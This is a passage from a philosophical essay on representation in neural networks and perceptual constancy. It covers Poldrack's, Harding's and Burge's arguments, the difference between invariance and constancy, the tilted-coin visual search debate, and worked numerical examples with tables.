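Poldrack thinks the training objective can settle what counts as an error in a trained network. Someone can alter a picture of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network labels it a gibbon. That label is wrong by the standard of the network's training, which minimised errors in naming objects, even if one could interpret its gibbon state as meaning "gibbon or altered panda". This standard works well for the label but applies less directly to a feature in the middle of the network. An ordinary classifier's objective doesn't include reflectance, so a whiteness feature can be incorrect only through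 its role in getting the labels right.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, so a list of tests for representation can leave misrepresentation out. This argument has some merit, since if the robot's arm were wired backwards, it would put a mug on the right shelf only when the whiteness value was incorrect. Harding allows for such cases by claiming only that incorrect representations typically make performance worse. The possibility of error is still worth keeping as a test, because it separates a state that stands for whiteness from one that merely correlates with it.

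The same paper objects that Harding's account ties representation to a task. A feature might then represent whiteness when a model sorts mugs by color but not when it counts them, which makes claims about the model less general. This is awkward for vision-language models, because every new question sets a new task. But whether a model uses a feature can depend on the question, so a claim about all tasks would need evidence from many of them.

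### Poldrack's argument from the number of possible images

Harding's criteria leave open whether any network meets them. Poldrack argues that any system that behaves intelligently must contain representations. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To behave adaptively, a system must connect the inputs it receives with suitable actions.
2. It could try to do this by trial and error, storing the value of each action for each input separately.
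3. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially, as with the photograph of Poldrack's cat. Two greyscale pixels already allow 65,536 combinations, and four allow about 4.3 billion. Even a fruit fly has about 5,600 light receptors in its eyes.
4. No system can experience more than a tiny fraction of these inputs, and one that stores each separately learns nothing about the rest.
5. So a system that copes with new inputs must have biases that match real regularities in the world. One such regularity is that a cat remains the same cat if its picture turns by three degrees.
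6. So the system must contain internal states that bear systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the world, and these are representations.

The argument is convincing as far as step 5. Poldrack accepts that memorising can work for small problems, such as choosing among a few slot machines, and perhaps for some habits, but it can't work for photographs.

Step 6 is harder to justify, because a system can fit the world without containing a state that stands for the relevant part of it. Baker and colleagues mention a robot whose legs suit many kinds of rough ground, so nothing inside it needs to represent the ground's texture. The shared filters of a convolutional network also suit a world in which objects can appear anywhere, but they are the same for every picture, so they can't carry information about what is in a particular picture.

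A simple mug sorter illustrates the gap. If the table's pixel value is above 30, the sorter labels a mug white when the mug's pixel value is above 100. Otherwise, it labels a mug white when the mug's value is above 20. The white mug has a value of 200 in the sun and 40 in the shade, so it passes in both. The dark grey mug has values of 40 and 8, so it fails in both. The sorter handles new mugs in both lights without memorising pictures, yet until it gives its answer, it contains no number that is the same for the white mug in sun and shade.

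The sorter's internal numbers still carry information and affect its answer. If that is enough for representation, step 6 follows almost trivially, but the beta cells qualify too. If representation requires more, good generalisation doesn't guarantee it. Anderson and Champion (2021) raise a related problem in *Some dilemmas for an account of neural representation*. They accept Poldrack's account of how neuroscientists use the word "representation", but find a tension between that broad use and the narrower class of states he defends. They conclude that he fails to show that those states are genuine representations.

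Poldrack's evidence about particular systems is stronger than his argument about all of them. In one experiment, researchers stimulated cells in a mouse's visual cortex, and the mouse behaved as if it saw a pattern that wasn't there. This shows that a neural state can affect behavior without its usual cause, which many philosophers also expect of a representation.

### Four cases

The table applies the criteria to four states. The unit in the last column is hypothetical. It responds stably to white surfaces, and its effects are not yet known.

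| | Heart rate, as a sign of excitement | Thermostat's metal strip | Edge-detecting cell in the visual cortex | Unit that responds to white surfaces in any light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries information | Yes, though exercise raises it too | Yes, about the room's temperature | Yes, about contrast at one place | Yes, about reflectance |
| Useful for the system's task | Hardly, since the heart's task is to pump blood | Yes | Yes, for finding objects | Only if the task depends on surface colour |
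| Usable format | Yes | Yes, the bend works the switch | Yes, for the next stage of vision | Yes, with no need to correct for the light |
| Used for that information | No, unless the brain monitors the heartbeat to gauge excitement | Yes | Very probably | Unknown without an intervention |
| Can misrepresent | No, a fast pulse after a run is not an error | Yes, if a lamp warms the strip in a cold room | Yes, but whether a shadow's border is an error depends on what the cell stands for | Only if the system uses it |
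| Mirrors a structure in the world | Barely | Only in that more heat means more bend | Yes, together with its neighbours, which map the visual field | Not alone, though it could belong to a scale of greys |
| Does a job beyond that of a cause (Ramsey) | No | Little | Some, as part of a larger system | Yes, if use of it explains correct answers in different lights |

The thermostat satisfies all three of Harding's criteria, whereas the white-surface unit may not. Some philosophers accept that the thermostat has a very simple representation. Others conclude that the criteria are too weak. Harding's account is compatible with either response, because she offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and not as a complete definition.

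Also requiring that a state can work without its usual cause doesn't exclude the thermostat, since a match held under the strip will switch off the heating in a cold room. A better test is how much we explain by calling the state a representation. The strip bends when it gets warm, and that explains everything it does, including its mistakes. The white-surface unit gives the same response to a mug with a pixel value of 200 and one with a value of 40, but different responses to two mugs that both have a value of 40. Its responses follow the mugs' reflectance rather than their pixel values. If later layers also use the unit, calling it a representation of whiteness compactly explains why the system gets so many different pictures right. Philosophers disagree about whether a stable response like this is enough to determine what the unit represents.

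### Is representation only a way of talking?

Deflationary philosophers doubt that there is a further fact about whether a state represents something. Egan (*Deflating Mental Representation*, 2025) holds that the core of a computational theory is a mathematical description of the function a mechanism computes. In this view, researchers add talk of edges or surfaces as a gloss to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain.

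The robot's whiteness feature fits this description well. Its value is a weighted sum of activations, and that arithmetic can be fully described without mentioning whiteness. Egan's view also explains how researchers can agree about exactly when a cell fires but disagree about what it represents, since they may be choosing glosses for different purposes.

But the gloss can't be chosen freely. Suppose someone photographs the same mug in a dimmer light that the network has not encountered. The feature should stay near 5 if "whiteness" is the right gloss, and fall if "brightness of the image" is. A deflationist can accept this and treat a good gloss as one that fits the mechanism and its surroundings. Deflationists and realists then disagree mostly about whether that fit should be called a representational property of the network. Baker and colleagues think this question matters much less once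 researchers recognise several legitimate notions of representation, although it still makes sense to ask whether a system has the structure that a given notion requires. Richmond, one of Baker's co-authors, defends a realist account of representational explanation.

A more radical view is that researchers could stop talking about representations altogether. Harding describes a version on which it is a mistake to say that neural networks represent anything. Researchers would then have to explain a network by other means, such as its weights and activations or the relation between its inputs and outputs. As a precedent from neuroscience, Poldrack concedes that researchers studying movement have learned more by describing how patterns of neural activity change over time than by asking what the activity represents. He thinks the representational approach has done much better in vision. Researchers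 could use the robot's weights and activations to calculate, picture by picture, where it will put each mug under a new lamp. But to identify what the misplaced mugs have in common, they would need to describe how the feature relates to the mugs.

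## What perceptual constancy is and how it differs from invariance

A unit that responds the same way to a white mug in the sun and in the shade is invariant to lighting. Perceptual constancy also requires the unit to respond differently to a grey mug.

### The definitions

Let *x*(*s*, *n*) be the input that a system receives when the distal property has the value *s* and the nuisance variable has the value *n*. For the mug, *s* might be its reflectance and *n* the strength of the light. Let *h* be a feature, which turns the input into a number or a vector. Then *h* is invariant to *n* if

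*h*(*x*(*s*, *n*)) = *h*(*x*(*s*, *n*′))

for every *s* and for all values *n* and *n*′ within some range. The broken unit mentioned earlier, which outputs zero for every image, passes this test perfectly. Constancy also requires that

*h*(*x*(*s*, *n*)) ≠ *h*(*x*(*s*′, *n*)) whenever *s* ≠ *s*′

and here the broken unit fails. A feature that meets both conditions can also tell two surfaces apart when they are in different lights, because the light makes no difference to its value for either of them.

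A feature *f* is equivariant if a change in the nuisance variable changes *f* by a fixed rule, whatever the object:

*f*(*x*(*s*, *n*′)) = *T*(*f*(*x*(*s*, *n*)))

The operation *T* depends on *n* and *n*′ but not on *s*. The edge filter described earlier gave 450 for the mug's edge in the sun and 90 in the shade, so *T* for that change of light is division by five. If the mug moves ten pixels to the right, *T* shifts the feature map by ten pixels. Invariance is the special case in which *T* changes nothing.

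An equivariant feature keeps information about the nuisance variable, which can be useful, since a robot needs the mug's position to reach for it. A model can also combine equivariant features to achieve constancy. If two features grow in proportion to the light's intensity, their ratio stays the same when the intensity changes.

Some inputs make constancy impossible. The white mug in the shade and the dark grey one in the sun can have the same pixel value, so a feature computed from that value alone can be invariant to lighting only if it gives both mugs the same number in every light. Constancy requires more input than that one pixel, or a narrower range of lights.

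### Paper in the shade and charcoal in the sun

Coal in direct sunlight reflects more light than chalk in shadow, as Daoust (2017) notes in *Seeing Things As We Do*, yet the coal looks black and the chalk looks white. For example, white paper with a reflectance of 0.9 sends 90 units of light to the eye when lit by 100 units, while charcoal with a reflectance of 0.05 sends 100 units when lit by 2,000. A system that measured only these amounts would rank the charcoal as slightly lighter than the paper.

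Now put each of them on a surface with a reflectance of 0.4, and divide the light from the object by the light from its surround. If *L* is the strength of the light,

(object's reflectance × *L*) / (surround's reflectance × *L*) = object's reflectance / surround's reflectance

and the light cancels out. The first four rows of the table show this working, and the last two show it going wrong.

| | Light from the object | Light from the surround | Ratio |
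| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper in shade | 90 | 40 | 2.25 |
| Paper in sun | 1,800 | 800 | 2.25 |
| Charcoal in shade | 5 | 40 | 0.125 |
| Charcoal in sun | 100 | 800 | 0.125 |
| Paper in shade, surround of reflectance 0.8 | 90 | 80 | 1.125 |
| Paper in a small shadow, original surround in sun | 90 | 800 | 0.1125 |

On the paler surround, the paper's ratio falls to 1.125, the same as a mid-grey sheet with a reflectance of 0.45 would have on the original surround. If a small shadow falls on the paper but not on its surround, the ratio drops below that of charcoal. So the ratio tracks reflectance only if the surround has its usual reflectance and the same light falls on the object and the surround.

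Human vision makes errors like the one on the paler surround. In simultaneous lightness contrast, for example, two identical grey patches look different on different backgrounds. Cohen, in *Perceptual Constancy*, explains that such effects occur because perceptual systems tend to respond to differences between magnitudes rather than to the magnitudes themselves. Comparing a patch with its surroundings could therefore produce constancy when the light changes but an error when the background changes.

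Vision scientists call the general difficulty an inverse problem. Many combinations of surface and light produce the same input, just as a rectangular table and various trapezoidal ones can project the same image on the retina, so the actual combination can't be determined from the input alone. The leading computational approach to colour is to estimate the light and remove its contribution, which Helmholtz called "discounting the illuminant". A system that correctly estimated the light on the paper at 100 units could recover the reflectance as 90/100 = 0.9. But it has to estimate the light from the same picture, which requires further assumptions.

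### Categories, adaptation and steady answers

Categorisation is one of several abilities that can be mistaken for constancy. It treats things with different colours, sizes and shapes as equivalent, whereas constancy for a property requires distinguishing its values. For example, if a classifier labels both white and grey mugs "mug" in every light, its output is invariant to the mugs' reflectance as well as to the light. Daoust holds that people can have a visual experience of a circle without classifying what they see as a circle. Similarly, a system could show constancy for the shape of an object that it cannot name.

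Sensory adaptation is a change in a sensor's sensitivity after recent stimulation, as when eyes adjust to a dark room. This helps with constancy when lower sensitivity in bright light cancels part of the change in the light. But adaptation depends on the recent input, whatever caused it, so it can also work against constancy. A camera that adjusts its exposure until the average pixel is mid-grey will turn a white sheet and a black sheet into nearly the same grey if each fills the frame. Cohen mentions a case from touch that Gibson reported in 1933. After blindfolded people had run their fingers over a curved surface for three minutes, a straight edge felt curved the other way.

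A steady final answer doesn't require a constant feature, as the mug sorter with two thresholds showed. Even a single threshold can hide a change in the feature. Suppose a model outputs "white" whenever some internal value is above 3, and the value for a white mug is 5 in the sun and 3.5 in the shade. The answer is the same in both lights even though the feature's value differs, and in slightly dimmer light the answer would change too. A feature can also stay constant while the answer changes, if later layers combine it with something that depends on the light.

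### Recovering a property twice and registering that it is the same

The philosopher Tyler Burge, whose theory makes constancy the mark of perception, defines constancy as a capacity to represent something "as the same" despite large changes in proximal stimulation. Green, in *Structure Constancy*, distinguishes two readings of this phrase. In weak constancy, a perceiver attributes the same property to things under two different conditions. In strong constancy, the perceiver also represents that two things share the property or that one thing has kept it.

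In the notation above, weak constancy requires only that *h*(*x*₁) = *h*(*x*₂) for two views of the same surface. Strong constancy also requires a state that depends on both views and signals that the surface is the same. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees on Monday and Tuesday has something like weak constancy, but nothing in it registers that the two days were equally warm.

Researchers can easily confuse constancy and invariance in experiments on networks. If they show a network two photographs of a mug separately and find the same value both times, the comparison happens in their analysis, not in the network. An image classifier that takes one picture at a time and keeps nothing in between can't compare two pictures, though it could compare the sunlit and shaded sides of one mug. A vision-language model that receives two photographs together could compare the mugs in them.

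Green's main example is a friend walking towards a café table. Her arms and legs swing, so her overall shape keeps changing, but her structure seems to stay the same. To show that vision represents this structure, he compares a drawing of a figure with two altered versions, one with the limbs turned about their joints and one with the joints moved to new places on the body. The drawing with the moved joints overlaps more with the original, point for point, but Green finds its change more noticeable. He relies partly on how the drawings look to him, but he also cites an experiment with unfamiliar shapes as evidence that familiarity with bodies isn't the whole explanation. If he is right, a small change in the input can greatly change the property that vision tracks.

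### When people see both sameness and difference

Textbooks often define constancy as a stable perceptual response across changing conditions, but Cohen objects that nothing would meet this definition. A plain ceramic cup half in shadow looks uniform in colour, but viewers must respond differently to its two halves, or they couldn't see the edge of the shadow. Two telephone poles, one a metre away and one 100 metres away, look the same size in one sense and clearly different in another.

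Experiments can bring out either response. Arend and Reeves (1986) asked people to adjust a patch under one light until it matched a patch under another light. People changed the patch a lot when told to match hue and saturation, but the same people changed it very little when told to make the patches look as if they came from the same piece of paper. Cohen concludes that perception represents some of the ways things are alike and some of the ways they differ, and that nobody has a general account of which similarities make something a case of constancy.

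The formal definition avoids part of this problem because it applies to a single feature rather than a perceiver's whole response. In the two-unit layer described earlier, one direction stayed at 5 for the mug while another fell from 10 to 5 as the light dimmed. But the definition doesn't explain which features make up how something looks, so it doesn't provide the general account Cohen demands.

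People can sort a tilted penny with circles and also with ellipses. Nothing can be both, yet a tilted penny doesn't give viewers the sense of contradiction that Escher's impossible drawings do. Cohen, in *Computation and the Ambiguity of Perception*, explains this by giving the two properties different places in a computation. The input represents the penny as affecting the viewer the way a head-on ellipse does, and the output represents it as round. A round penny can affect the viewer this way, so the two representations don't contradict each other. People can also match the lighting in two scenes when asked, which Cohen takes as evidence that they represent the viewing conditions as well.

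This challenges Smith's defence of direct realism, which relied on constancy. Smith described attending to the changing aspects of perception as "unnatural and sophisticated". Cohen replies that a theory of perception must explain all of a perceiver's responses, including the sophisticated ones.

### Properties or relations

So far *s* has been a property of an object on its own, such as its reflectance. Buccella (2020), in *Perceptual constancy*, calls this the traditional view, on which perception discounts the context and recovers properties that don't depend on the perceiver. She argues that this view focuses too much on vision and doesn't explain how constancy guides action. On her alternative, the Relational Invariance view, constancy is the capacity to track relations that stay the same, either between things in a scene or between something in the scene and the perceiver. Patterns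 of change in the proximal input over time specify these relations, and perceivers can sometimes control the changes by moving.

When the white paper moved to the paler surround, its ratio fell from 2.25 to 1.125. The new value is a mistake if the system is supposed to recover the paper's reflectance, but correct if it is supposed to track how the paper relates to its surround, because that relation changed. The ratio alone doesn't show which task the system has, but how later stages use it might. For example, a robot that moved the paper from the white pile to the grey pile because its ratio fell would be using the ratio as a measure of reflectance.

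The formal definition is compatible with both views, since *s* can be a relation. Buccella's argument seems most persuasive for reaching and walking, which depend on an object's distance relative to one's own body. It is less persuasive for recognising the same white mug on a different table, where the mug's relation to the old table doesn't help. Her view also implies that a model given a single still photograph lacks the changes over time that specify these relations, while a model that processes video has them.

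Daoust questions a different assumption, that perception is accurate to the extent that it matches the physical property. Psychologists commonly measure constancy on a scale from a match with the retinal image to a match with the physical property, as in the colour constancy index, and people rarely reach the physical end. If accuracy required a full match, most ordinary perception would be inaccurate. Daoust proposes judging perception by how useful it is for action, for which partial constancy is often enough. Even if one rejects this account of accuracy, the human results are a good reason to treat the equality in the definition as an ideal and to ask how closely a network approaches it.

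### Does a tilted plate also look elliptical?

Smith and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel hold that a tilted coin or plate looks round and in no sense elliptical. Cohen and others hold that it looks round in one way and elliptical in another. Both sides had relied mainly on introspection. Morales, Bax and Firestone (2020) tested this with visual search, in which people look for one object among others. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Morales gives the example of a red book, which is harder to find among orange books than among green ones. Likewise, if a tilted coin looks somewhat elliptical, it should make a real ellipse harder to find.

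Participants saw two "coins", an ellipse facing them head on and a circle, and had to pick out the ellipse. In the easy condition the circle also faced them, and in the hard condition it stood at an angle, usually so that its image had the same proportions as the ellipse. Participants took longer in the hard condition in all nine experiments, which included different sizes of coin, moving images, squares and trapezoids, a delay before participants could respond, and real objects instead of pictures.

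In *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, Morales and Firestone call the proposed explanation perspectival similarity. It means that a tilted circle and a head-on ellipse share some aspect of their appearance that a head-on circle lacks.

Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived*, argued that the experiments provide no support for this. (One of them is Tyler Burge, and the other is the vision scientist Johannes Burge.) A tilted coin differs from a head-on one in its shading, its highlights and its visible rim. When the outlines match, people have to rely on these other cues, which Burge and Burge consider weaker and less reliable as a group, and weaker cues tend to make people slower and less accurate. They calculated the accuracy for each condition separately, which the original article had not reported:

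| Experiment | Accuracy with a head-on circle | Accuracy with a tilted circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: still images | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| 5: moving images | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 6: moving images and a delay | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| 8: real objects | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| 9: real objects and head movement | 98.4% | 97.2% |

All nine experiments followed this pattern. Experiments with larger slowdowns also tended to have larger drops in sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.91. Burge and Burge added that better controls couldn't fix the design, because without shading, a rim or some other cue besides the outline, nobody could tell a tilted circle from an ellipse.

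Morales and Firestone replied that perspectival similarity predicts the drop in accuracy too. People are slower and make more mistakes when they look for a red square among red triangles than among blue ones, because the red shapes look alike in one respect, their color. They also pointed out that a visible rim or different shading gives people extra ways to tell the coins apart, which should make the hard condition easier.

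They took the argument about weak cues more seriously. In Experiment 6, people had to look at the coins for a full second before responding. In Experiments 8 and 9, people had real wooden coins in front of them for nearly half an hour, and had all already shown that they could identify the shapes perfectly without time pressure. A later experiment used a viewing distance that earlier research had found best for judging shape with two eyes. The slowdown appeared in all of these experiments.

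This makes weak cues an unlikely explanation for the results with real coins, but still a possible one, because people could know the shapes perfectly well and still need slightly longer to confirm which is which. Morales and Firestone say the results don't fully decide the issue. The most reasonable reading is that something in the process leading to the response treats the tilted circle and the ellipse as alike.

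It is much less clear that this something is perception. Burge and Burge distinguish perceiving from merely sensing. They argue that people looking at a tilted plate perceive its circular shape and its orientation, and merely sense the elliptical projection on the retina. They allow that people can be conscious of "some elliptical shape", but deny that people perceive it. Morales and Firestone reply that this is enough for their argument, which was against the view that a tilted plate does not look elliptical in any sense. Burge and Burge had also read them as proposing a new entity between the plate and the retina, which Morales and Firestone deny. On this point the two pairs disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests.

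The experiments don't show that the similarity is conscious either. In a comment on Morales, Cohen noted that reaction times cover every step from seeing to pressing a key, so the delay could arise after perception or in unconscious processes. *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search* (Henke and Weksler, 2024) develops an explanation in which unconscious representations guide attention. For example, early visual areas might fail to distinguish the two outlines, which would slow the search even if the coin consciously looks simply round.

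### What each side would predict about internal states

A system might process three pictures: a circle seen head-on, the same circle tilted by 60 degrees, and an ellipse seen head-on that is half as high as it is wide. The tilted circle and the ellipse have roughly the same outline. The table gives three codes that a layer might use. The shape value is twice the object's own ratio of height to width, the tilt value is 1 for 60 degrees, and the outline value is the ratio of height to width in the image.

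| Code | Head-on circle | Tilted circle | Ellipse | Distance from tilted to head-on circle | Distance from tilted circle to ellipse | Distance from head-on circle to ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape and tilt | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Shape and outline | (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 |

Perspectival similarity requires the tilted circle to be closer to the ellipse than the head-on circle is. Only the code for shape and outline has this property, and in that code the tilted circle is still closer to the head-on circle than to the ellipse. One vector can therefore show both constancy and perspectival similarity. Adding tilt to the code, by contrast, moves the tilted circle further from the ellipse.

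If a tilted coin doesn't look elliptical in any sense, we would expect the states behind its appearance to resemble the code for shape alone or the code for shape and tilt. But Smith and Schwitzgebel are describing conscious appearance, so they could accept that states people aren't aware of encode the coin's outline. Morales and Firestone would expect the outline to affect the states that guide the choice of coin, although they leave open which stage those states belong to. Cohen's account predicts that outline-like states come first, as inputs to a process that outputs shape, and that both can guide responses.

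Burge and Burge expect early states to encode the projected outline and later ones to represent shape and orientation, but they say the later states keep traces of the outline. They note that higher visual areas in the brain retain information about viewpoint even as the object's own properties become easier to decode. Finding an outline value in a late layer would therefore also fit their account, and they would deny only that the value represents the plate as elliptical.

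An experimenter could test how a system uses the outline by raising the system's value for the outline's height-to-width ratio from 0.5 to 0.6 before it calculates the plate's shape, while leaving its tilt value at 60 degrees. At that tilt, the plate's height-to-width ratio is the outline's ratio divided by 0.5. A system that uses the outline as evidence about the plate would therefore calculate a ratio of 1.2, for a plate taller than it is wide, whereas a system that treats the outline as the plate's shape would calculate 0.6.

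## Whether constancy shows that a system represents its surroundings

Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that any sensory system with perceptual constancies represents its surroundings. He was writing about animals, but the argument could be adapted to a vision model whose features stay the same when the light changes.

Burge contrasts perceiving with merely sensing, and gives human smell as an example of sensing. Airborne chemicals reach receptors in the nose that have the biological function of registering them. According to Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Burge thinks this is enough to explain states of smell. We can say that such a state represents a chemical, but saying so adds nothing to the explanation. Seeing the size of a mug is different, because the light that reaches the eye doesn't settle how big the mug is.

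His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. If surface stimulation and biological function fully explain a sensory state, the state is not a perception. It has no accuracy conditions, meaning conditions under which it would be correct.
2. The stimulation that reaches the eye underdetermines the scene, since many different scenes could have produced it.
3. Perceptual constancies nevertheless enable a system to respond to the same distal property across large changes in stimulation.
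4. To explain how constancies do this, and why they sometimes fail, scientists have to describe the resulting states as accurate or inaccurate about the distal property.
5. If the best explanation of a state can't do without accuracy conditions, the state really has them.
6. So a system with perceptual constancies has states that represent its surroundings.

Burge is confident that constancy is sufficient for perception, and conjectures that it is also necessary. He doesn't require perception to be conscious, so blindsight would apparently count as perception, as Coliva (2012) points out in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge*.

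### Underdetermination and unconscious inference

Underdetermination is the inverse problem described earlier, and a simple camera shows how it arises for size. If an object of height *H* stands at distance *d*, and the sensor is a distance *f* behind the pinhole, then

height of the image = *f* × *H* / *d*

A 10-centimetre-tall mug one metre away produces an image of the same height as a 20-centimetre-tall jug two metres away. Infinitely many other pairs of height and distance would produce the same image height, so image height alone gives no evidence for one pair over another.

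Helmholtz proposed that vision works by unconscious inference, as if it reasoned from sensations to their likely causes. The psychologist Stephen Palmer holds that the visual system makes assumptions about the world that are usually true and produce illusions when they are false. Ganson and colleagues stress that such an assumption has to explain both successes that the stimulus alone couldn't and the particular mistakes that people make.

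They illustrate this with Gilchrist's theory of how people see shades of grey, which includes the rule that the surface sending the most light to the eye counts as white. Suppose the white paper from earlier, with a reflectance of 0.9, lies on a surface with a reflectance of 0.4 under 100 units of light. The paper sends 90 units to the eye and the surface sends 40. If the paper counts as white, at 0.9, the surface gets a value of 0.9 × 40/90 = 0.4, which is correct. Now replace the paper with charcoal that has a reflectance of 0.05. The surface sends the most light, so it counts as white, and the charcoal gets 0.9 × 5/40, or about 0.11. Both values are 2.25 times too high. (Gilchrist's full theory has further rules, so people's errors needn't be this large.)

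Examples like this support step 4. The same rule produces correct values in one scene and incorrect values in another, and it's hard to say what the rule explains without calling those values correct or incorrect.

Burge doesn't think the visual system literally makes inferences. He calls rules like Gilchrist's "formation principles" and treats them as laws that describe how the system turns stimulation into perception. In his view, the system doesn't represent these principles, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws. Only the resulting perceptions have accuracy conditions. This makes his argument easier to apply to networks, because a network's weights could suit a world where light usually comes from above even if no activation represents that fact.

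### Constancy and missing information can come apart

Burge ties constancy to the problem of missing information. Ganson and colleagues argue that a system can have either one without the other, and one of their examples is seeing distance by convergence. When both eyes fixate a nearby point, they turn inwards. If the eyes are a distance *a* apart, and their lines of sight to a point straight ahead meet at an angle *θ*, the point's distance is

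*D* = *a* / (2 tan(*θ*/2))

If a person's eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart, the point they are looking at is one metre away when their lines of sight meet at an angle of 3.72 degrees, and two metres away when the angle is 1.86 degrees. The brain can get this angle from signals about the position of the eyes, so it doesn't need to make assumptions about the scene. Yet Burge treats convergence as a clear case of perception.

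Burge replies that the geometry doesn't guarantee that anything is at the fixated point, and that abnormal stimulation can cause illusions. Ganson and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant. Convergence has to provide the distance to the fixation point, and the angles determine that distance whether or not an object is there.

Burge also claims that convergence involves a constancy, because a red circle and a blue square can look equally far away despite stimulating the eyes differently. Ganson and colleagues answer that psychologists don't call every kind of stability a constancy. Lightness constancy interests psychologists because the amount of light from a surface mixes the effects of the surface and the illumination, which the visual system has to separate. An object's colour and distance aren't mixed together in this way. If any stability were enough, smell and taste would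 have constancies too, since people can still detect juniper in very slightly diluted gin.

Fruit flies provide the opposite case. A fly turns in the direction the scene around it moves, but its own turning also moves the image across its eyes. If the scene is still and the fly turns 30 degrees to the right, the image shifts 30 degrees to the left. A fly that responded to this shift would turn back to the left, which would shift the image to the right, and so on. The fly can avoid this by cancelling the shift with a signal from its motor commands. It then has a kind of direction constancy, but no information was missing, so Burge should count this as computation without representation. He seems to deny that some cases of direction constancy are real constancies, a response that Ganson and colleagues consider ad hoc.

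These cases are a serious problem for the claim that constancy is both necessary and sufficient for perception. But they don't affect a narrower argument about constancies that do overcome an ambiguous input, such as lightness or the whiteness of a mug in a photograph.

### Do the explanations need accuracy?

Step 4 is the most controversial, and Ganson and colleagues argue against it with examples from the philosopher Fred Dretske. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards suitable temperatures because receptors in its membrane set off chemical reactions that affect how it swims. If its environment changed so that the same receptor state indicated something else, the bacterium would still respond in the same way. What the state indicates therefore plays no part in explaining the behaviour. By contrast, a rat that has learned to find treats near white walls would stop going to the walls if they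 stopped indicating treats.

An animal could have sophisticated constancies and still respond to their output with a fixed reflex. Ganson and colleagues conclude that the accuracy conditions would then explain no more than they do in the bacterium. Dretske traces the origin of representation to learning. Burge has replied that our best theories of learning already assume that the learner can represent things. He also thinks that perception makes even inflexible action more sophisticated. Neither reply shows what the accuracy conditions would help explain about a fixed reflex.

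A better reply on Burge's behalf is Shea's point that accuracy helps explain success. A frog that misjudges the size of a fly may snap and miss. Someone who knew only which nerve cells fired could predict that the frog would snap, but not that it would miss.

Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, doubts that scientists need the notion of accuracy to explain frog vision, though Burge counts frogs as perceivers. She cites Neander's finding that researchers who study frog brains rarely talk about what a cell's activity represents, and judge the frog's responses by whether they are appropriate. Springle therefore thinks it is simpler to regard constancies as robust ways of responding to the world than as attempts to describe it.

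Burge distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. An animal might live longer if its predator detector often gave false alarms, for instance because the alarms made it stronger and more agile. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he describes the job of perceptual states as "to get something right, not to get something done". Springle uses this distinction against him, arguing that if a system can be useful without being accurate, its success in guiding action doesn't show that its job is to be accurate. Her example is an automatic surveillance camera that keeps a suspect in view without recognising what it is following.

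She proposes that perceptual states represent in the way that instructions do. An instruction can be appropriate or inappropriate, but not true or false. In the mug-sorting robot, it would be hard to decide whether a high value means "this is white" or "put this on the top shelf", because the value has only one use. If a vision-language model used the same feature to name a mug's colour, compare two mugs and choose a matching saucer, it would be more natural to read the feature's value as a description, since no single action goes with it.

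Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, ask why it should matter that constancies concern things outside the body. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in the body's core temperature, and it can go wrong by starting when there has been no drop. Burge doesn't count this as inaccuracy, because the shiver indicates a state of the body. But it isn't obvious why an error about something outside the body should be a different kind of error. Burge says constancies separate reality from appearance. Adams and Maher answer that the retinal image is as real as the table that causes it, so it isn't a mere appearance. They also doubt that variation in the image is what matters, since surely we perceive both spheres and cubes, even though a sphere's outline, unlike a cube's, is the same from every direction.

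Burge could reply that the eye lacks a kind of information that the body has about temperature. The body has receptors for temperature, but no receptor in the eye responds to reflectance alone, so the visual system has to derive reflectance from the responses of its receptors. This is a real difference between the two cases, and it doesn't depend on distance from the body. But it doesn't explain how accuracy conditions arise, and for that Burge has to rely on the claim that scientific explanations need them.

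Adams and Maher's second objection is that genuine representation requires a system that can respond to its own errors, and constancy mechanisms alone can't do this. If someone says that a window should be shut, the window is subject to a standard but can't do anything to meet it, whereas a person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can. Adams and Maher suggest that vervet monkeys may belong to a system that responds to its own errors, because some evidence, which other researchers question, indicates that adults punish infants for false alarm calls.

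This requirement would make representation much rarer than Burge thinks. It may also confuse being wrong with being able to correct the error. A printed map with a missing bridge is wrong even though it can't correct itself. Adams and Maher would say that the map's standard comes from the people who made it, as the window's does. So the objection is strongest against views like Burge's, on which perceptual states have accuracy conditions in their own right.

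### How well constancies track the world

Another line of attack is on step 3, because people's constancies are often incomplete. Springle reports a review by Carlson (1977), which found that judgements of size and shape depend on how experimenters phrase the question:

| What people have to report | Typical result |
| --- | --- |
| How the object projects to the eye | Close to the projected size or shape |
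| How the object looks | Between the projected and the real value, or equal to the real one |
| How the object really is | Equal to the real value, or overcorrected |

In a 1902 experiment, Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that the cords looked parallel. People set them further apart at the far end. This suggests that things look somewhat smaller when they are farther away, although they don't seem to shrink as much as their images on the retina do.

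Granrud found that young children gave the same judgements of how large a distant object looked and how large it was, unless they could reason about the effects of distance. Children develop this reasoning between the ages of about five and ten. He concluded that size constancy for distant objects comes from judgement, not perception. Springle draws on this and on work by Hatfield to argue that perception doesn't give us an object's real size, so constancies are poor evidence that perception has the function of describing the world accurately.

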